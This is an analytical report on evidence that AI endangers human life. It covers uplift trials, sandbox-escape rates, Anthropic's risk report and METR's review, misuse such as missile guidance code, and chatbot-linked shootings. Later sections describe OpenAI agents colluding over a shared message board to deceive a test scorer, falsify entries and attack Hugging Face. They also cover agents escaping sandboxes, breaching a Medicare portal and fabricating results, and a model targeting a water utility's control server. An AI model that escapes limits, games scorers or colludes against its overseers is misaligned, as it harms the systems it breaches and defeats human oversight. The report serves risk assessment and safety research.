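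METR wants researchers to start designing trials of expert teams now and expects them to be considerably harder. Experts are scarce and expensive, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. The work also needs closer supervision because it could produce something dangerous.

### More time and more obstacles

Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours over eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask anyone for advice. A determined group of attackers could practise for years and recruit people who already had the skills.

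With more time, more people in both groups would probably finish. The gap between the groups might grow or shrink, but there are some signs that it would shrink. At Los Alamos, the AI group's lead fell from two people to one when participants had a second attempt. At Active Site, people with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average than people without it. Both results fit the idea that part of AI's effect is to speed up people who would have succeeded anyway. If so, AI would make less difference to a patient attacker than to one who gives up easily or fears being caught.

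Attackers would also face obstacles that the trials removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, the materials and ready-made pieces of DNA. Participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, hide their work, handle a dangerous pathogen, produce it in quantity or release it. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants who succeeded could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves.

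These missing obstacles make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not necessarily reduce AI's relative contribution. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing the laboratory work from 5% to 7%, and the attacker has a 1% chance of getting past everything else, with or without AI. The chance of a successful attack then rises from 0.05% to 0.07%. AI still multiplies the chance by 1.4, but the increase is 0.02 percentage points instead of 2. If AI also helped with the other obstacles, the multiple would be larger than any laboratory trial could show. In June, Anthropic's teams reported that AI helped least with acquiring and producing an agent, where the physical difficulties are greatest.

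## Tests of AI models and developers' own risk reports

Uplift trials need many participants and take weeks or months, so developers rely mainly on tests of the model alone. They can run these tests thousands of times before a release and repeat them on the next model. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice network. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it stays within its permissions when exceeding them would let it complete the task.

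In a June progress report on AI agents, METR (2026) assessed agents' capability separately from their propensity to attempt harmful actions. For capability, it cited a benchmark in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. For propensity, it charted incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its user's wishes and how deceptive it had been.

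### Why a threat to life needs more than capability

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control, which also apply to any other threat to life from AI. The system must have the capability to cause deaths, a propensity to act in ways that cause them, and the opportunity to do so. An anaesthetist, for example, has the capability and the opportunity to kill a patient on any working day, but very rarely has the propensity.

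The propensity relevant to misuse is a model's readiness to help someone do harm, while the one relevant to loss of control is how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. A model might refuse every question about poisons and still exceed its permissions while repairing a program, so a good result on one propensity is weak evidence about the other.

Developers can reduce harmful propensities through training and limit opportunity by restricting access. Capability usually rises with each release because customers pay for it. Anthropic made a small exception for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company held back the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development.

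Alarming test results are easier to interpret than reassuring ones. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can break into that network, but a model that fails may have had too little time or the wrong tools. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that scores can change with details as small as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

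### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Some security specialists thought the alarm excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about the model's real-world effect, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

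In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It separated two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make the program do something its owner has forbidden.

To measure skill at exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this skilled would have arrived around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. Defenders therefore had several fewer months to prepare.

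The review also explains why people disagreed. Some had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and those two were about equal. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in skill would hardly show.

The evidence on finding flaws looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations were searching much harder at the same time as they got better tools. The rise therefore can't show how good the models are at finding flaws.

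By contrast, in a small test on the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, though curl may also have had few left to find. The review concludes that the model's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which would save human experts a good deal of time.

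Anthropic has since run a fairer comparison by giving every model the same 1,829 flaws to find. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, Help Net Security reports. Other people had already published the flaws, so the models' training data may have included information about some of them.

None of these tests measured danger to life directly. A cyberattack kills people only if it disables something they depend on, such as a hospital or a water supply, and the backups also fail. The most relevant tests are therefore attacks on whole simulated networks. Epoch AI reports that in one such simulation, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reports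 in the trade publication Digit. *Section 3*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that in outside tests the model failed to take over a simulated network of operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. That failure matters more for human life than most of the successes, but the results are a lower bound, according to the same summary, because the model did better when testers let it work longer.

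### How often Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where a model can work without access to anything outside. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and gave the model more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. The testers counted how often it used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security reports the rates for five models, and the last column converts them into numbers of scenarios.

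| Model | Share of scenarios | Per 1,800 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 378 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, and it happened as the models became more capable. It is good evidence that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. The difference between the last two models amounts to only about three scenarios, which is too small to be meaningful.

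The rate does not predict how often the model would overstep in ordinary work, because most of the scenarios left it a choice between breaking out and giving up, whereas most real tasks have a legitimate solution. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, broke out in 21% of the scenarios, but Anthropic's monitoring of the model found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The two figures count different things, since a scenario can involve many responses, but the gap is too wide to estimate the second from the first.

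The rate is also weak evidence about lethal behaviour. Nobody's life was at stake in the scenarios, and using a stray password to finish a task is far milder than killing. The misbehaviour that Anthropic's monitoring found in Mythos 5.1 was likewise aimed at completing the user's task, and none of it was openly malicious. The test does measure whether a model respects a limit that blocks its goal, and ignoring such a limit could contribute to a lethal accident if, for example, the limit were the maximum pressure of a boiler.

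Even a perfect score would not rule out rare disasters. If a model never took a harmful action in 1,800 independent scenarios, its true rate in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 1 in 600, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be tolerable for stealing a password, but it would be far too high for an act that could kill thousands of people, and no developer can run enough scenarios to rule out a rate of one in a billion. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that this makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

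### From test results to a verdict of "low" risk

A developer's risk report combines such results into an argument about the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic published one in August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment covers the risk that models with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with those systems or with the decisions people make there. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in the August report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

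Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the verdict with eight claims. In plainer words, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting without people noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has discovered.
4. Undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain situations can be expected to do little harm.
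5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has examined enough of the ways in which harm could come about.
8. There is little risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

The first claim is about capability, the next three are about propensity, and the fifth and sixth are about opportunity. This structure makes sense because a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together. If there were a 5% chance that a model had severe hidden misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail, the risk would be 1%.

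That calculation is valid only if the safeguards work as well against a model with hidden misalignment as they do in general. A model that could hide its misalignment from testers would probably also be better than average at evading monitors. If the safeguards failed against such a model 80% of the time, the risk would be 4%. The first claim therefore matters a great deal, because a model that is poor at concealment is easier both to test and to monitor.

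The third claim has a similar weakness. Anthropic supports it with its experience with earlier models and with training processes it designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Each of these supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic argues that together they justify "very unlikely". Several pieces of moderate evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models were sound. If all the tests have the same blind spot, testing the finished models adds little to the evidence from earlier ones.

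Anthropic lists some of these weaknesses itself. It accepts that its models might be better at covert action than it believes, and that their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. It also gives its final verdict as a word, which readers may take to mean very different probabilities. Someone could fairly call a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe low, but it amounts to a nearly 10% chance over ten years.

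### METR's review of the verdict

METR published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not retest the models for the review, so they could judge only whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion.

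Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe regardless of its tendencies or how badly people monitor it. Capability is also the easiest of the three to check from outside, because anyone with access can give a model hard tasks and see where it fails.

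A model that can break into computer networks may still be "limited", because hacking is only one part of what it would need to cause a catastrophe by itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found a similar limit. According to a summary by URIBurner, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on a small scale without permission, but could not have made such an operation robust enough to withstand much resistance.

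Jurkovic and colleagues had less confidence in the safeguards. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have viewed the fifth and sixth claims too favourably.

On alignment, Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone can hold this view and still agree that the risk was low. A doctor may reasonably guess that a young patient's headache is harmless, because most are, and still say that the examination was too brief to rule out a tumour.

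Their most serious criticism was that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. As with RAND's search for a route to extinction, finding nothing is more reassuring when the search is better. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise a false alarm, the effect of a "low" verdict depends on how often the methods would detect a high risk. If they would detect it 95% of the time, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1%. If they would detect it only 40% of the time, it should fall only to 13%.

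METR had also mostly agreed with the conclusions of Anthropic's earlier reports while doubting the arguments for them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In March 2026 it accepted the rating "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

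Reassurance based on limited capability also weakens as models improve. METR's November analysis found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again rated the risk as low. METR and the AI Security Institute tested the underlying model before release, but METR's October verdict does not cover it. Each new model needs a new argument, and the part METR found most convincing becomes harder to make each time.

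### Developers' conflicts of interest

A company that assesses its own model chooses the tests, interprets the results and earns money if the verdict allows a release. This can bias the results even if no one is dishonest. Staff have a strong incentive to look for mistakes in a test that gives an alarming score, but may report a reassuring score without checking it. If they corrected only the errors that made the model look dangerous, the published results would be too favourable even though every correction was justified.

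The bias can also make a model look more dangerous. A developer benefits if customers think its model is powerful and regulators think it is well behaved. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. A company's claims of high capability and low propensity therefore call for the most caution. Admissions that go the other way, such as Anthropic's decision to raise its own risk rating from "very low" to "low", deserve more weight.

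Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company has repeatedly put safety before profit. In a reply to a critic that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei points out that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, which probably lost it much of a lead of several months. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for safety, but weaker evidence that it estimates risks correctly, because a cautious company can still misjudge them.

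David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson isn't a typical employee, since he resigned in protest, but few people know more about how a company produces these reports.

Anthropic also had Claude review its risk assessment. A model can help find gaps in an argument, but its opinion on whether models like it are misaligned should count for very little, because if they were, there would be strong reason to distrust the review.

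Outside reviewers are a better check, though the company still controls what they see and publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's November analysis, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers who do not want to rely on Anthropic's word have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

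Even limited outside review has changed what Anthropic knows and publishes. In May 2026 METR found that another section of the company's February report, on AI that automates AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering records to share with METR came across a fourth incident in material that their own search for security incidents had missed.

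Reviewers could hold a company more accountable if it said beforehand which test results would change its verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Claude Mythos 5.2 is low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He wants to know, for example, what score on its biology tests would have led the company to conclude that the model had crossed the next danger threshold. Without such a number, the company can decide at each release that the scores, though slightly higher than before, are not yet high enough.

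## Recorded misuse and recorded incidents with AI agents

Outside the test conditions that developers arrange, police, journalists, security firms and the developers themselves have recorded cases of people using AI to do harm and of AI agents doing damage nobody had asked for. How strongly a case indicates danger to human life depends on who chose the harm, what AI added, whether anyone was injured or killed, and how reliable the source is.

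### Missiles, warships and viruses in Anthropic's threat report

The most detailed record of misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical. Almost all of them involved its ordinary models rather than the more capable Mythos and Fable classes.

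A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, which steers a missile in flight, for three weapons programmes. The programmes included a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through, partly because the group hid what the software was for. The group then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours the group asked Claude to work out why.

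People chose the harm here, and AI did engineering work for them. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. It also notes that the people in its weapons-building cases already had the hardware and expertise, so the risk AI added is smaller than the list of missiles suggests. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot* describes the work as an apparent effort by the Houthi rebels. If that is right, AI was adding to an existing arsenal, since the Houthis were already firing long-range missiles at Israel in 2023. Better missile guidance could still cause deaths. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude before its accounts were banned, so the bans did not undo the help.

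A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The design let an onboard model choose targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that anyone used the swarm in combat.

An Iran-linked user had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces. All the material was public, including the names of personnel in the captions of military photographs. Claude collected and sorted it, which a team of analysts could have done more slowly. Anthropic describes no attack that drew on the handbooks, but it sees only what passes through its own service and would probably not know if somebody had used them.

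The biological cases are easy to misread. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, so that it spread more easily and evaded immune defences. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Such research can help in designing both vaccines and weapons, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The Times of Israel nevertheless reported that the company had thwarted efforts "to create a biological weapon".

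The work continued after the request was blocked. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The operator regained access within days of the ban and changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude later helped edit the chikungunya project's research outputs, so Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

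In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A variant that spread between people could be catastrophic, because the virus has killed about half of people with confirmed infections. Anthropic's filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged those models' help to be mainly clerical. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents the biological cases as evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls, not "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases support this modest conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence that anybody is using AI to make a biological weapon.

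### The theft of Mexican government records

In December 2025 an unknown hacker began using AI to break into Mexican government systems. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the attacks, said the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal (2026). Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure is a count of records, not victims. Claude at first warned the hacker that the requests looked malicious, but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

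The parties dispute some of the details. Gambit reports that the hacker turned to ChatGPT whenever Claude ran into problems, but OpenAI says its tools refused. Mexico's electoral institute had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied there had been one. There is little doubt that the attack happened, because Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts. Its size is less certain, because the estimate comes from Gambit, which announced $61 million in funding the day it published.

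The campaign bears on human life mainly because one of its targets was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes how Claude searched the utility's office network for the hacker and identified a server connected to the systems that run the physical plant. The hacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Claude rated the server a valuable target and tried to log in, but failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the hacker reached the plant's controls. The case is hard to classify as misuse alone, because a person chose to attack the utility but the model singled out the most dangerous part of it.

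Dragos concludes that AI let the hacker write tools in hours rather than days or weeks, but gave the hacker no new capability against industrial equipment. Dragos also warns that attackers now need less knowledge of industrial systems. Many hackers would not recognise the controls of a waterworks if they came across them, and that ignorance has been a form of protection. In Monterrey, the remaining protection was an ordinary login page.

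### How a cyberattack can become a cause of death

A cyberattack that interrupts medical care can kill people. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust announced that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack. Public accounts of the attack do not mention AI.

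It is seldom clear whether a cyberattack caused a death. After a 2020 cyberattack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf, an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to a more distant hospital, where she died. German prosecutors opened a homicide inquiry but dropped it because they could not show that the delay had killed her.

A count of individual victims will also miss most deaths of this kind. If an attack delayed treatment for 2,000 seriously ill patients and raised their risk of dying from 3% to 3.5%, 70 would die instead of 60, and no doctor could tell which ten would otherwise have lived. Researchers could detect the extra deaths only by comparing death rates.

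AI affects the start of this chain by helping more people carry out more attacks in less time. If it doubled the number of attacks on hospitals and changed nothing else, it would account for half of the resulting deaths, although no investigator could link it to any particular patient's death. So far the evidence covers only the first part of the chain. The cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report were mostly theft, extortion and espionage, which can do great damage without interrupting anyone's medical care. One gang claimed that it could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which is about as close as those attacks came to physical equipment.

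### Shootings in which the attacker had consulted a chatbot

The deaths most directly connected to AI misuse come from shootings. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. According to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), the accused, a student, spent nearly three hours that morning asking ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings. He also asked when the student union was busiest. He has pleaded not guilty. The state attorney's office released the chat logs, according to WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026), so this is one of the few cases in which prosecutors rather than a company made the evidence public. Mother Jones reports that six people were injured, while WLRN reports five.

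On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, six of them at a school, and died by suicide. OpenAI had closed one of the killer's accounts in June 2025 over discussions of gun violence. It decided not to tell the police, although some employees urged it to. The killer also had a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes repeated conversations about building and using firearms, as well as fantasies about mass shootings.

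CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine does not disclose its sources. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that OpenAI lost a court bid to keep the logs secret, so other people may soon be better able to check the magazine's account.

Showing that a killer consulted a chatbot is much easier than showing that fewer people would have died without it. Search engines and gun forums offer much of the same information, but a chatbot answers follow-up questions at any hour, and no one else is in the conversation who might become alarmed. In Florida, the gunman's last question before the shooting was about a shotgun, which then failed, and he killed with a pistol. That answer apparently made no difference, but the others may have.

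A chatbot might also affect an attacker's resolve. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT responded with enthusiasm when the Tumbler Ridge killer sent it a photograph of a homemade ammunition magazine. But it repeatedly suggested crisis lines to the Florida student, who had sent it more than 6,600 messages in a year, many expressing loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Nobody can tell from the logs alone what either person would have done without these replies.

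In the Canadian case, the police would have had eight months to intervene if OpenAI had contacted them in June 2025. Not contacting them would be a failure to pass on a warning, which is different from uplift. An attacker who planned with library books would have given no such warning.

Officials have been quicker than courts to blame the software. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." OpenAI denied the allegations. The attorney general sued the company in June and asked in September for a halt to its development work (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). In separate suits over the FSU shooting, OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third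 Party' Crime*, 2026). Those suits were undecided on 25 November, when the company asked a federal court to dismiss amended versions of them (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). In Canada, the police investigation was still open in late September, and police had not said whether they would seek charges against OpenAI.

Ten people died in two attacks whose known or alleged perpetrators had consulted a chatbot. Florida's attorney general holds ChatGPT partly responsible for two of those deaths. As of late November 2026, no court had found that AI caused any of the ten deaths, and no official investigation had publicly concluded that it did. Mother Jones mentions further alleged cases in Finland and elsewhere in the United States.

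### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step written reasoning.

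OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, the "flag", to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

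Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so hundreds of them looked for a way to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, and METR concludes that their main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had not switched on any check of how flags were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

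METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because it would help the group. Some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small trials. Wherever METR saw agents' reasoning about such tampering, they were trying to trick the scorer rather than mislead people.

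The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack took part. Either contact with the group or the impossible tasks that led agents to the board made them much more likely to take part, and METR's figures are not enough to tell which.

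The agents damaged the security of computer systems, but METR describes no injury to any person. People also regained control, at least at Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the company cut off their access the next day, although intrusions into OpenAI's own systems went on longer. The attack was therefore not a severe loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

The trivial aim does not show that the behaviour was harmless. An agent that attacks a company's servers to improve its test score might attack a hospital's servers if it expected to find the same information there. But it might also stop before a step that would obviously endanger people. METR could not settle this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

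OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and could redact non-public information from the report. OpenAI and METR agreed on the seven questions to be answered, most of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. One of them, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, more bluntly calls the incident a major warning shot.

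### The Medicare portal and smaller incidents

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

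Both judgements are reasonable. A portal for insurance data does not control patient care, and there are no reports that anyone was harmed. But an agent that could enter a health system without permission might also have changed something in it. If it had altered records that doctors use, three months would have been long enough for a wrong entry to injure a patient.

METR has collected 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases establish that such behaviour recurs, but they cannot show how often, because nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period.

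### Who reports the cases

Most of this record comes from companies that build AI or sell protection against it. Outsiders have been able to check some of the cases, but none completely.

| Case | Main source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Missile software, naval targeting, chikungunya | Anthropic | None published |
| Mexican records | Gambit Security | Dragos examined the attack on the water utility |
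| Florida shooting | Chat logs from prosecutors | Several newsrooms have read the logs |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Mother Jones, from undisclosed sources | Police investigation open, logs no longer secret |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR, within limits agreed with OpenAI |

A company may overstate a threat to make its product look powerful, and The Times of Israel notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report. But Anthropic also admits facts in the report that reflect poorly on it, including that Claude helped monitor dissidents across many sessions without its safeguards intervening, and that the operator behind the chikungunya work came back within days.

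Companies may also leave some facts undisclosed. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists matters OpenAI had still not disclosed after publishing its own investigation. The public learned from The Wall Street Journal, 11 days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, that OpenAI had closed the killer's account.

The larger gap is misuse that no company can see, which includes misuse of an openly published model on the user's own computer. One of the Chinese weapons researchers in Anthropic's report was already using such a model alongside Claude. Anthropic also observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since careful ones disguise their purpose, so the record overrepresents clumsy offenders. Governments could fill some of the gap but publish few details, although MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has said it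 has caught terrorists exploiting AI.

The rate of misuse cannot be calculated from the recorded cases because nobody knows what share of misuse is detected. Anthropic described five biological cases. If it detects half of such cases on its service, the true number is about ten, and if it detects one in 50, the number is about 250. A rise from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better detection.

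Reporting bias matters much less for mass death, because a thousand sudden deaths would be news whether or not any company announced them. But AI's part in them might remain hidden if the attacker left no computer for the police to examine, or if nobody realised there had been an attack. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

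### What the absence of a catastrophe can show

AI is not known to have caused mass casualties. The deadliest attack described here killed eight people, and AI's contribution to it is uncertain. People who doubt the danger often cite the absence of mass casualties, which is evidence for their view, but the record is too short to be a good guide to rare events.

A calculation known as the rule of three shows how poor. Suppose an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is

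(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as compatible with a clean record if it would produce such a record at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest compatible value, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. If a surgeon has performed an operation 300 times without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

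ChatGPT became public at the end of November 2022, so the world has had four years of widely used chatbots. At 95% confidence, four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly chance of anything from zero to about 53%. The rule of three, a common shortcut for this upper limit, gives 75%, but it is inaccurate with so few trials. Counting in months gives much the same limit, because 48 months without a catastrophe are compatible with a chance of up to about 6% a month, or roughly 53% over a year. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

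Counting conversations would give a larger *n*, but it would not rule out catastrophes next year. If people had held a trillion conversations with chatbots and none had led to a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate would be about three in a trillion. At that rate, another trillion conversations next year would produce about three catastrophes.

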